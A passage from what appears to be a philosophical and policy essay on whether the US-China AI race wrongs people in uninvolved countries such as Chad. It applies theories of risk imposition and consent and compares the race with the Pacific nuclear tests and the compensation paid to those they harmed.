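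Maheshwari and Nyholm's explanation uses the idea of domination from republican political philosophy. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, someone who can expose you to danger without having to answer for it dominates you, even if the danger is slight or never comes. Maheshwari and Nyholm look for three features: a difference in power, dependence that is costly to escape, and power that the people subject to it cannot control. Domination can also be mutual, as it is between two drunk drivers on the same road and, arguably, between the United States and China in the AI race.

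The test case has all three features. Chad cannot impose a similar risk on the United States, and Chadians cannot leave the planet or control what the racing states do. The herder therefore has a complaint, and he would have much the same one if the added risk were far smaller.

The main difficulty with the theory is that even trivial risks may count as domination. A stranger throwing a frisbee in the park exposes other people to a tiny risk at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that this may involve a little domination, but say the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. They then need some way to compare domination with benefits, and defenders of the race will say its benefits are enormous. Maheshwari and Nyholm also admit that the theory does not obviously cover babies, because it relies on Philip Pettit's account of domination, which is about relations between adults.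 Nearly half of Chad's people are under 15. A baby there has no will for anyone to override, but it would be odd if the race wronged only the adults.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson begins with a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when that right can be overridden. If a greater benefit to anybody were enough, society could sacrifice the repairman. If only a greater benefit to the person at risk counted, nobody could drive, since a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit me. He therefore allows exchanges of risk, in which I accept the risk from your driving and you accept the risk from mine.

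People also exchange different kinds of risk. One factory puts you at risk to make something you don't use, while a distant factory puts its own neighbours at risk to make something you do use. Hansson therefore asks whether a whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. Such a system could still leave workers in a very dangerous job only slightly better off than they would be outside society, while their employers live in comfort and safety, so he adds that it must be fair. On his final rule, you may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The justification has to address her exposure in particular, not just show that the risk is worthwhile overall.

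The race fails this test if it is a system by itself, because the herder gives up far more than he gets. Its defenders could reply that it belongs to a larger system. Rich countries took risks to develop vaccines and antibiotics, which have probably saved the lives of some of the herder's relatives. Hansson does not specify where one system ends and another begins, so this reply is hard to rule out. But Chad would keep its existing vaccines if the race stopped, so they cannot count as something it gets in return for bearing the race's risks. Even if they did count, the benefits of modern technology have gone overwhelmingly to other countries, and Hansson requires that benefits be shared fairly.

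Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's rule a requirement that the system not involve domination. This would matter if the racing states sent Chad so much medicine that the herder was better off on balance, because he would still be at their mercy.

### What could be justified to each person

Contractualists think an act is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tests this by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the act. He compares people's objections one at a time and does not add them up. A million people with headaches, for example, do not together have a stronger objection than one person who would die.

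When an act involves risk, it matters when people make their objections. Ex ante contractualists judge the act by each person's prospects before the outcome, while ex post contractualists judge it by what would happen to each person in the end. Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon's original view was ex post.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, uses a choice between vaccines to show how ex ante and ex post reasoning differ. A virus will kill a million children unless the government acts. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the virus. Ex ante, every child should prefer the riskier vaccine, and Frick thinks that is enough to justify it. Ex post, about a thousand children will die, and each of them loses far more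 than a child with a paralysed leg.

The dispute is about whether to discount complaints by the probability of harm. Frick would treat each child's complaint as one about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. His opponents say that some child is certain to die, and that this child's complaint should not be discounted just because nobody yet knows which child it will be.

Aaron James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists judge ex post, they struggle to justify most public policy, since almost any big road or building programme will kill someone. If they judge ex ante, it is unclear how they differ from people who just add up costs and benefits. James still prefers the ex ante version.

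Defenders of the ex post version have some answers. Scanlon, as quoted in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, thought that people could reasonably accept dangerous projects if the builders take enough care. Holm argues in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) that the ex post view is still a live option, though he grants that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. The ex ante view also has trouble with compensation, because if good prospects were all that anyone could ask for, the child who died would have had no complaint. Richard Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated.

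### A risk that strikes everyone or no one

Those arguments assume that some people will be lucky and others unlucky. Suppose AI were like a pollutant that gave each Chadian a separate 1 percent chance of dying. About 200,000 people would die. Before the outcome (ex ante), each person's complaint would be about a 1 percent chance of death. But it would be practically certain that some people would die, and their complaints after the outcome (ex post) would be about death itself.

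Extinction is different because either everyone dies or nobody does. There is a 99 percent chance of no victims, so the ex post contractualist can no longer say that somebody is certain to be harmed. He has to decide what to do when there may be no victims.

He could discount their complaint by the probability that anyone dies. That probability is 1 percent, the same as the herder's own chance of dying, so the ex ante and ex post views agree about how strong the herder's complaint is. If he refuses to discount, the race is plainly wrong, but so is almost every other act, because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Discounting seems the better choice.

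The herder's complaint is then that his chance of dying rises by a net 0.9 percentage points. This is serious, but contractualists must compare it with the complaints of people who would lose if the race stopped. An 80-year-old American with heart disease might have a 10 percent chance of being saved by medicines that racing brings forward. If only the size of each person's stake mattered, her complaint would be stronger and the race could go ahead.

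Most contractualists would treat the two complaints differently, because the American would be missing out on help, whereas the racing states would be endangering the herder's life. People generally have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. It is less clear how much this difference matters when the danger is a 1 percent chance of an accident. The herder's complaint is probably still stronger, because a patient whose own country chose to wait would have to show that strangers had a duty to bear the risk for her. But a contractualist who disagreed would not be obviously mistaken.

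Contractualists also have trouble explaining why extinction is worse than many separate deaths. Since they don't add complaints together, a 1 percent risk that everyone dies seems no worse for the herder than a 1 percent risk that only he dies. But in an extinction he would also lose his children, everyone who speaks his language and everyone who might have remembered him. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value in their own lives depends on others living after them. If so, each person has a stronger complaint about a risk of extinction than about an ordinary risk of death, and contractualists can accept this without adding complaints together.

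### The verdicts

| Theory | Test | Does the race wrong the herder? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Do total gains exceed total expected harm? | Not if the world gains on balance | Different estimates of the gains |
| Rights with compensation | Has everyone at risk received payment? | Yes | Payment in advance |
| Loss of safe options | Does the risk remove options he needs, and could he reasonably reject it? | Probably, though the lost options are hard to identify | A benefit large enough that he could not reasonably object |
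| Domination | Can others endanger him at will and with impunity? | Yes | A real check on the racing states |
| Fair system | Does a fair system of risks work to his advantage? | Yes | A much larger share of the benefits, or a lower risk |
| Ex ante contractualism | Can one justify his prospects to him, compared with other people's? | Probably | Stronger claims on the other side |
| Ex post contractualism | Can one justify the possible outcomes to each person? | Probably, if complaints are discounted; certainly, if not | As for ex ante, if complaints are discounted |

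Some of the verdicts depend on the size of the risk. At an added risk of 0.1 percent, the herder's chance of being killed equals his chance of being saved. At one in a million, he would gain a great deal on balance. Someone who judged only by his prospects would then have no objection, and Hansson would only ask whether his share was fair. Maheshwari and Nyholm would still object that the racing states answer to nobody.

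Even a small risk adds up if developers take it repeatedly. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If each company accepted that risk separately for every new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50 percent by the 35th release. At 1 percent, it would take 69 releases. A racing state therefore has to defend the combined risk of the whole series, including its rival's releases, and not just the small risk of one release.

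The theories could all be wrong, and nobody can be sure which is best. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) discusses how to judge risks when moral theories disagree. The theories disagree little about the test case, because only someone who adds up all the harms and benefits might side with the racing states, and then only on optimistic estimates of the medical benefits. But they recommend different remedies. Nozick would have the racing states pay compensation, Hansson would have them share the benefits fairly, and Maheshwari and Nyholm would put a check on their power.

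### When the parties are states

These theories are about people, and a state has no life to lose apart from the lives of its people. If the race made Chad richer on average, its government might consider the risk worth taking even if all the money stayed in the capital. That would satisfy a version of Hansson's rule that applied only to states, but the herder would be no better off. The rule therefore has to apply to individuals, even if states do the bargaining.

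Fairness is also harder to achieve between states. A government that lets people drive also builds hospitals, makes drivers buy insurance and runs courts where victims can sue, but no world government does this for the AI race. Treating every risk that crosses a border as wrong for that reason would bring back the paralysis, since France could not run a nuclear reactor near Germany. In practice states have settled for the duty of prevention, which requires due diligence and so resembles Scanlon's requirement of enough care. This duty works tolerably well for reactors because many countries have them and each accepts a similar risk from the others. Only two states impose the risks of the race, and Chad cannot offer or threaten anything comparable in return.

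Domination, however, applies easily to states. Maheshwari and Nyholm intend their account to cover groups and institutions as well as individuals. A state can have Chadians at its mercy without wishing Chad any harm or even thinking about it. The United States and China cannot excuse themselves by saying that a company built the model, just as Canada could not excuse itself by pointing to the smelter's owner.

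## Have the exposed countries consented?

Consent can make a dangerous act permissible. A boxer may punch an opponent who has agreed to fight, and a surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation, but doing either to a stranger in the street would be a crime. If the herder in Chad had agreed to bear the risks of the AI race, most of his complaints against the racing states would no longer hold. Neither the United States nor China has asked him. Their defenders might still say that countries like his have agreed indirectly, by signing declarations about AI, using the products or not protesting, or that they would have agreed if asked because the terms are good.

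### What valid consent requires

The modern rules on consent come mostly from medicine. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners. The trial produced a code of research ethics that begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*).

To give valid consent, a patient has to understand roughly what she is agreeing to. She doesn't need exact odds. Patients often join trials of drugs with unknown side effects, but the doctor has to tell them the side effects are unknown. The patient also has to agree freely. When the US Navy asked the people of Bikini Atoll in 1946 to leave their home for nuclear tests, it already governed the islands, so it is hard to call their agreement voluntary. A patient's consent also covers only the treatment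 she agreed to, so letting a surgeon take out her appendix does not mean agreeing to lose a kidney. She must be able to refuse beforehand and, if the treatment can still be stopped, to change her mind.

The hardest condition of consent for the AI race to meet is the power to refuse, because a Chadian who objects to the race is as exposed to its risks as one who doesn't.

### Declarations, purchases and silence

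In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed alongside the United States and China, but Chad did not. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to cooperate in understanding and reducing it. This is decent evidence that those governments knew about the danger, but not that they consented to it, because nobody asked them whether the United States and China should race each other.

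Using AI products is even weaker evidence of consent. A student in Lagos who uses a chatbot accepts its terms of service and perhaps the risk that it will give her wrong answers. Deleting it would not change her chance of dying in an engineered epidemic. Philosophers had a similar argument about whether people consent to a government by living under it. John Locke thought that even someone travelling on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not accept the captain's authority just by staying on board, when the alternative is to jump into the sea.

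Risk analysts have a more careful version of the argument, which infers from the risks people already accept that they would accept a similar risk from a new technology. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), calls this implied consent and finds several problems with it. It needs an objective way to show that two risks are similar, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. It assumes that people's choices in a market show what they would accept outside one, and that their values don't change. It also lets the experts who make the comparison decide for everyone else. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the method, estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. If he was even roughly right, what the student accepts from a chatbot is very weak evidence of what she would accept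 from the race. Her use of it might still weaken her claims in some other way.

Silence can amount to consent, as when a chair proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions for this in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). People must know they are being asked to agree, have time and an easy way to object, and not suffer badly for objecting. International courts treat silence in much the same way. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a French map that put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, partly because Thai officials had received the map in 1908 and had not objected for decades. Those officials had a document in front of them and every reason to check it, whereas Chad's government has received nothing comparable about AI.

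Many countries have spoken out. Kazakhstan's president signed the call for control of frontier models, and other leaders used the UN General Assembly in September 2026 to demand limits on the race to superintelligence.

### What they would have agreed to

Doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking, because nearly everyone would want to live and the patient cannot answer. Perhaps the states racing to build AI can similarly assume that a country like Chad would accept a small risk in return for medical cures and economic growth.

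But Chadians are conscious and can be asked what they think. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a well-known example of why a guess about what someone would agree to can't replace their consent. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, had you offered. On Tuesday I discover that it is a masterpiece. You cannot make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that I would have agreed on Monday.

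Defenders of hypothetical consent usually reply that what matters is whether rational people would agree under fair conditions. Wong objects that the justification then comes entirely from the fairness of the conditions, and consent adds nothing. He also doubts that one imaginary bargainer can represent everyone when a technology might change what a good human life is. A Californian engineer and a Bhutanese monk could both be rational and still disagree about whether to live alongside superintelligent machines, even safe ones.

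So this argument depends on whether the bargain is fair. On the figures used earlier, the race is ten times more likely to kill the herder than to save him, so he would be foolish to accept the bargain.

### Consent in international law

Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law, one state's valid consent to another's act "precludes the wrongfulness of that act", but only in relation to the state that consented and only while the act stays within what that state agreed to (United Nations, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). The Commission finished the articles in 2001, and the General Assembly annexed them to a resolution that December (United Nations, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). They are not a treaty, but courts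 often rely on them.

Foreign troops are the usual example. A government may invite an ally's soldiers to train on its territory, where they would otherwise have no right to be. A government that agrees to 500 soldiers in one province has not agreed to 5,000 in the capital.

Consent would matter legally if racing to develop AI breached the duty to prevent harm to other countries. If Kazakhstan agreed by treaty to bear the risks of American frontier development, it could no longer complain that the United States had wronged it, but Mongolia, which had signed no such treaty, still could. The United States would need a similar agreement with every exposed country, and these agreements would not cover systems much more dangerous than the ones they described.

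A state must also have actually consented. Other states may not legally presume that it would have agreed, whatever the merits of hypothetical consent in philosophy. The person who gives consent must have the authority to do so. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, it claimed that Czechoslovak leaders had invited its troops, but the country's government condemned the invasion. Consent also cannot excuse the few acts that international law forbids absolutely, such as genocide, but reckless AI development is not one of them.

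### Asking eight billion people

Häggström's taxi driver asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking. The driver also knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new model, and there is far more to gain and lose from AI. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

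GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and caused no catastrophe, but that does not make it acceptable to have taken the risk without asking. A taxi driver who jumps a gap in a bridge without asking the passengers has done something wrong even if the taxi lands safely. Those passengers at least chose to get into the taxi. A herder in a country outside the AI race is more like a sailor on a ship passing under the bridge, who is exposed to the risk without having made even that choice.

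The only precedent Häggström gives for risking everyone's lives is the first nuclear test. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and judged it very unlikely, but recommended further work. The project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 without asking the rest of the world.

His point that small risks accumulate over many releases creates a further problem for consent. Suppose someone would accept a total extinction risk from AI of 2 percent, and agrees to the release of one model that carries that much risk. She has then reached her limit, so the next release needs her consent again, and she has every reason to refuse. A company that asks about one model at a time could get consent for each release from people who would have refused the whole series.

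Häggström rejects the view that nobody may build dangerous AI until everyone agrees, drawing on Hansson's work on informed consent outside medicine. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but a person who could veto a dam could stop it for the whole valley. If everyone affected by a project can veto it, nobody will build anything large. If they cannot, calling the procedure informed consent is misleading, because people have no way to opt out. Hansson adds that nobody can say exactly who the affected people are. He also thinks that consent comes too late, since people can only accept or reject a finished plan when they should have helped to shape the alternatives.

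Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective, democratic consent. He thinks they need it even if nothing goes wrong, because success would upend the labour market and most of society. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

One objection is that cars and the internet also transformed society, and no country held an election on whether to allow them. This seems a good reply to the concern about jobs, because legislatures could regulate cars as problems appeared. It is a much weaker reply to the concern about extinction, because no legislature would be left to correct the mistake.

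A bigger problem is that most of the people at risk could not vote. Häggström wants consent from "the population at large", but the elections that could most easily change the race are American, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. A US president who won a landslide on a promise to build superintelligence would have no mandate from people in Chad. Majorities can also bind minorities partly because the minority may win next time and reverse the decision. Nobody can reverse an extinction, so even a worldwide majority would have less authority here than majorities normally do.

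### The geoengineering debate

Häggström thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A single country could do this and change the weather for everyone, and nobody could opt out.

The Oxford Principles for governing geoengineering recommend that scientists notify and consult the people their research affects and, wherever possible, ideally obtain their prior informed consent. Wong thinks explicit consent of this kind faces severe difficulties, because nobody could collect it from billions of people, let alone from those not yet born, and it is unclear how to inform people about effects that scientists themselves don't understand.

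Wong also thinks that people who insist on explicit consent are assuming a particular view of democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those affected take part in making it. Someone who believes in representative democracy could be satisfied if people accept the institutions that decide for them. Wong does not choose between these views. He says one could start from a theory of democracy and work out what consent it requires, or start from the particular project and the political beliefs of the people it affects. In the second case, a project that affects an indigenous people might have to follow that people's own customs for making decisions.

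The less demanding standard doesn't help defenders of the race. Even if consent to an institution is enough, that institution must represent the herder and have made the decision. The US government and OpenAI do not represent him, and Chad's government made no decision about the race.

The race also compares badly with geoengineering in other ways. Cooling the planet is meant, at least in principle, to benefit everyone, whereas much of the point of racing is to get ahead of a rival. Geoengineers would have a definite plan to put to other countries before they began, but AI companies release models continually and often cannot predict what the next one will do. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a country could stop spraying particles, though the sudden warming that followed might be dangerous.

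### When a government agrees for its people

If Chad's president signed a treaty accepting the risks, it would normally count in law as Chad's consent, however he came to power. International law generally treats whoever effectively governs a country as able to commit it. This makes practical sense, because if only elected governments could make agreements, many countries could not make even routine ones, such as fishing treaties.

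But a rule that makes fishing treaties possible does not show that a dictator can sign away his people's moral complaints. Wong reports a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that a decision on geoengineering is legitimate if it is made by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. The Taliban fail this test for Afghan women. If the Taliban accepted the risks of the race in return for diplomatic recognition, Afghan women would have the same complaint as before.

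Under the doctrine of odious debt, a people need not repay money that a despot borrowed without their consent and spent against their interests, if the lender knew this. Courts have rarely applied the doctrine, mainly because creditors would stop lending if they had to judge every borrower. The moral idea behind it is still sound, and it fits AI fairly well, because the racing states know which countries have governments that their people did not choose.

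Kazakhstan's government, though not freely elected, could probably accept a data centre on its people's behalf, since the benefits are local and a later government could close it. The authority a government needs to accept a risk for its people should depend on how grave the risk is and whether anyone can undo it. Extinction is the gravest harm and cannot be undone, so accepting a risk of it should require the most authority.

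Elected governments have more authority to consent, but it is limited. Parents can agree to an operation on their child but cannot sell the child's kidney, because they hold their authority for the child's benefit. Spain's parliament could perhaps accept some added risk for Spaniards after an open debate and a vote. A communiqué signed by its ministers at a summit would not be enough, and parliament could not accept the risk on behalf of the Portuguese.

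### What people say when pollsters ask

Opinion polls are not consent, but they are evidence about whether people accept the risk. The most direct questions about superhuman AI come from the United States and Britain. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, and the pollsters first explained terms such as "superhuman AI". The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent thought it should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its report should be read with some caution. But a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, described in Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, found 60 percent in favour of banning "smarter-than-human" models.

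People give milder answers when the question is about AI in general. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults, most wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it.

The best comparison across countries is a September 2026 poll for Politico by Public First, a London polling firm, which surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Respondents chose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, with France, Spain, Canada and the United States in between, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Between 31 and 40 percent wanted development to continue. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) adds that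 55 to 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Canada and Britain, 53 percent would accept their country falling behind in return for safety, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026).

These results show neither consent to the race nor overwhelming refusal. The timing of the interviews probably affected them. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) notes that the interviews took place while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news.

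A Russian poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026 asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to the figures in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), a combined 59 percent said the fears were justified and a combined 31 percent said they were exaggerated. Someone can think the fears are justified and still want to take the risk, so the poll measures worry rather than consent.

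Poorer countries look more enthusiastic about AI, though pollsters have mostly not asked them about the risks of an AI race. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (The National, 2026) covers a Future Investment Initiative Institute survey of more than 61,000 people in 32 countries. In the Global South, 43 percent doubted that AI would create more good jobs than it destroyed, compared with 70 percent in richer countries. People who expect AI to bring better jobs can still object to a race that might kill them, and 85 percent of all respondents wanted a global framework to regulate AI.

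Many people also know too little about AI to consent to its risks. The Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States in early 2025, in person in countries such as India and Kenya. Futurism reported that only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France. Awareness has surely risen since, but people can hear a lot about chatbots without understanding a risk of extinction. As reported, none of these polls included a question about whether people would accept a specific probability of catastrophe.

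## Nuclear testing in the Pacific

Decades before the AI race began, the nuclear arms race put people at risk who had no part in it. They made all three claims against the states responsible, asking them to stop, to hear their views and to compensate them. The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, France conducted 193 in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, and Britain tested in Australia and in what is now Kiribati.

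### Bikini, 1946

After the Second World War the US Navy wanted to learn what atomic bombs would do to ships. It needed a remote lagoon with few inhabitants and chose Bikini Atoll, where 162 people lived. They owned the land, so the Navy had to ask them to leave. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that the Navy decided to move them only after their leaders considered the request and agreed. They add that Marshallese custom gave the islanders no way to refuse such a request from a more powerful party, and that the Americans may not have known this.

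The Bikinians chose Rongerik from several "temporary" homes. It was an uninhabited atoll that belonged to the people of Rongelap, and by early 1948 the Bikinians were starving there. The Navy moved them to a tent city beside a runway on Kwajalein, and later that year they went to Kili, a small island with no lagoon to fish in and nowhere for ships to dock.

Even if the 1946 agreement was voluntary, it can hardly have covered the later hydrogen bomb tests. The bombs tested in the summer of 1946 each had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. In 1953 the United States resumed using Bikini, this time for hydrogen bombs, one of which was more than 600 times as powerful.

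### Castle Bravo, 1954

The United States set off the Castle Bravo bomb on 1 March 1954. Planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). As Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains, the designers had underestimated how much the lithium fuel would contribute. But they had calculated that the device could produce at most 15 megatons, and had sent that figure to the test's scientific leaders eleven days before the test.

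Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, blamed the fallout on a shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this because the winds that mattered were within about 10 degrees of the forecast, and a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated inhabited atolls. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so he had little reason to exaggerate the government's fault. Their account is more damaging than Strauss's because it means the task force could have foreseen much of the contamination.

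The task force also had safer options. Dropping the bomb from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the scientists would have lost their measurements, and the devices were probably too heavy for the largest American bomber. The task force fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges, partly to reduce fallout, but fired Bravo on a reef because the instruments needed solid ground. The weather had been somewhat better a day or two earlier, when the bomb was ready, but the commander's orders forbade a test before 1 March. The Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away for the much smaller tests in 1946, and the task force had evacuated another atoll, Ujelang, before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, but it evacuated no one before Bravo in 1954.

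Fallout reached Rongelap within hours. Sixty-four people were on the atoll and another 18 were fishing at nearby Ailinginae. By nine that evening the commanders had enough information to conclude that they would have to evacuate Rongelap, but faulty communications held up the survey flights. They removed 28 American servicemen from Rongerik on 2 March and the people of Rongelap on 3 March. By then the islanders had received about 130 roentgens of radiation, more than 30 times the task force's limit of 3.9. Many later developed burns and lost their hair.

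Estimates of the number of people exposed differ. The National Security Archive counts 236 islanders, including those on Utrik, farther east, and *The Bravo Accident* counts 239. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 residents were overexposed, which probably includes some 400 people on Ailuk whom the task force never evacuated.

Fallout also reached the 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. The United States had drawn that area to keep spies out rather than to protect health. The test became a world scandal only when the crew reached port two weeks later with radiation sickness. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

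### The petition

On 20 April 1954 the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations, which had placed their islands under American administration and supervised such territories through its Trusteeship Council. Eleven members of a committee of the Marshallese Congress signed, along with 100 other citizens, and they explained that collecting more signatures would take three months by ship. In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), the petitioners call the American administration the most agreeable they can remember, then ask for an immediate end to the tests.

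If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the good of all the world's people and could not be moved, they asked the United States to take every precaution, evacuate people first, teach them about radiation and pay for the property they had to leave behind.

The Trusteeship Council considered three responses. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to stop testing. India wanted it to wait until the International Court of Justice had advised whether testing in a trust territory was lawful. Belgium, France and Britain proposed letting the tests continue with precautions. *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, a State Department memorandum by Gerig, records the votes. Only the Soviet Union voted for its own draft. India's lost by seven to two, with three abstentions, and Australia and New Zealand were among those who voted against it. The third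 passed by nine to three, with the United States voting for it even though its own tests were at issue.

Hansard (1954), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the United States accepted the recommendation on precautions. In its reply to the petition, the United States called the suggestions "eminently reasonable" and said there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. In the 1960s doctors began finding thyroid tumours in people who had been children on Rongelap.

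The petitioners' fallback also gave the United States an argument for testing. In *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory*, apparently written for the council's 1956 session, officials quoted the petitioners' phrase about absolute necessity and said the tests met that condition. The petitioners had not said who should judge necessity, so the United States judged it. The Marshallese repeated their petition that March. Three weeks later the council approved the next series of tests, provided the United States took all necessary safeguards, according to *Item from the News Ticker* (1956). Fifty-three of the 67 tests took place after the first petition.

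The precautions helped, since no later test in the islands harmed people on the scale of the Bravo test. But the Marshallese had asked for a veto or, failing that, for safety and fair payment. They got safer tests but no veto, and the payments took decades.

### Who got paid

The United States compensated Japan first, giving it $2 million in January 1955, ten months after Bravo, for damage from the 1954 tests. The diplomatic note called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary, and set aside the question of legal liability. Kuboyama's widow had already received a cheque for about $2,800. According to the National Security Archive, the US ambassador wanted a quick settlement to avoid bad publicity.

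The Marshallese had worse injuries and waited much longer for compensation. In 1964 Congress voted $950,000 for the exposed people of Rongelap, about $11,000 each. Japan was an ally whose government could press for payment, whereas the Marshallese were represented abroad by the government that had injured them. The strength of the two claims had little to do with the difference in treatment.

Official assurances were unreliable too. According to the Nuclear Museum, the people of Rongelap went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 on a Greenpeace ship because they feared the remaining radiation. Some Bikinians returned after President Johnson declared their atoll safe in 1968, but the US government removed them in 1978 when it found too much radioactive caesium in their bodies. In 1979 the Marshall Islands Nitijela (1980), the islands' parliament, formally notified the United States that it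 was liable for the damage it had done to Bikini "for its own security and military power".

By the early 1980s islanders were suing in American courts for billions of dollars. The Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986 and made the Marshall Islands self-governing, ended those suits. In section 177 the United States accepted responsibility for compensating the Marshallese for the tests. It paid $150 million into a fund, and the Marshallese government agreed that this settled all claims, "past, present and future". About 58 percent of voters had approved the Compact in 1983, but opposition was strongest in the communities the tests had harmed most.

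The agreement also created a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide what individuals and atolls were owed, and set aside $45.75 million of the fund's expected income for its awards. The tribunal awarded more than $90 million for illness alone. For the land, it based clean-up costs on the standard that the US Environmental Protection Agency used at home, on the reasoning that Marshallese people deserved the same protection as Americans. Its land awards, and what it could pay towards them, came to roughly the following:

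| Atoll | Year of award | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enewetak | 2000 | $386 million | $1.6 million |
| Bikini | 2001 | $563 million | $2.3 million |
| Utrik | 2006 | $307 million | Nothing |
| Rongelap | 2007 | $1,031 million | Nothing |

The tribunal paid less than 0.2 percent of what it had awarded for land. The four atolls had also received about $184 million from the fund over fifteen years, but even counting that money, most of the awards went unpaid.

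The settlement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more money if newly discovered injuries made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". The islands asked in 2000, but the State Department advised Congress that they did not qualify. The islanders also returned to court, where American judges had dismissed their earlier claims in the late 1980s, partly because it was too early to tell whether the fund would be too small. In 2009, when the tribunal had almost run out of money, a federal appeals court held that the settlement had removed its power to hear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

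Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada test site were better compensated. Under a 1990 law, those with certain cancers could claim $50,000 each. Congress added money when funds ran short, and by 2024 the programme had paid more than $2.5 billion, including payments to uranium workers. The United States did not meet even the standard that the Swiss court set in the shooting-range dispute, which required a canton to treat its neighbours no worse than its own people.

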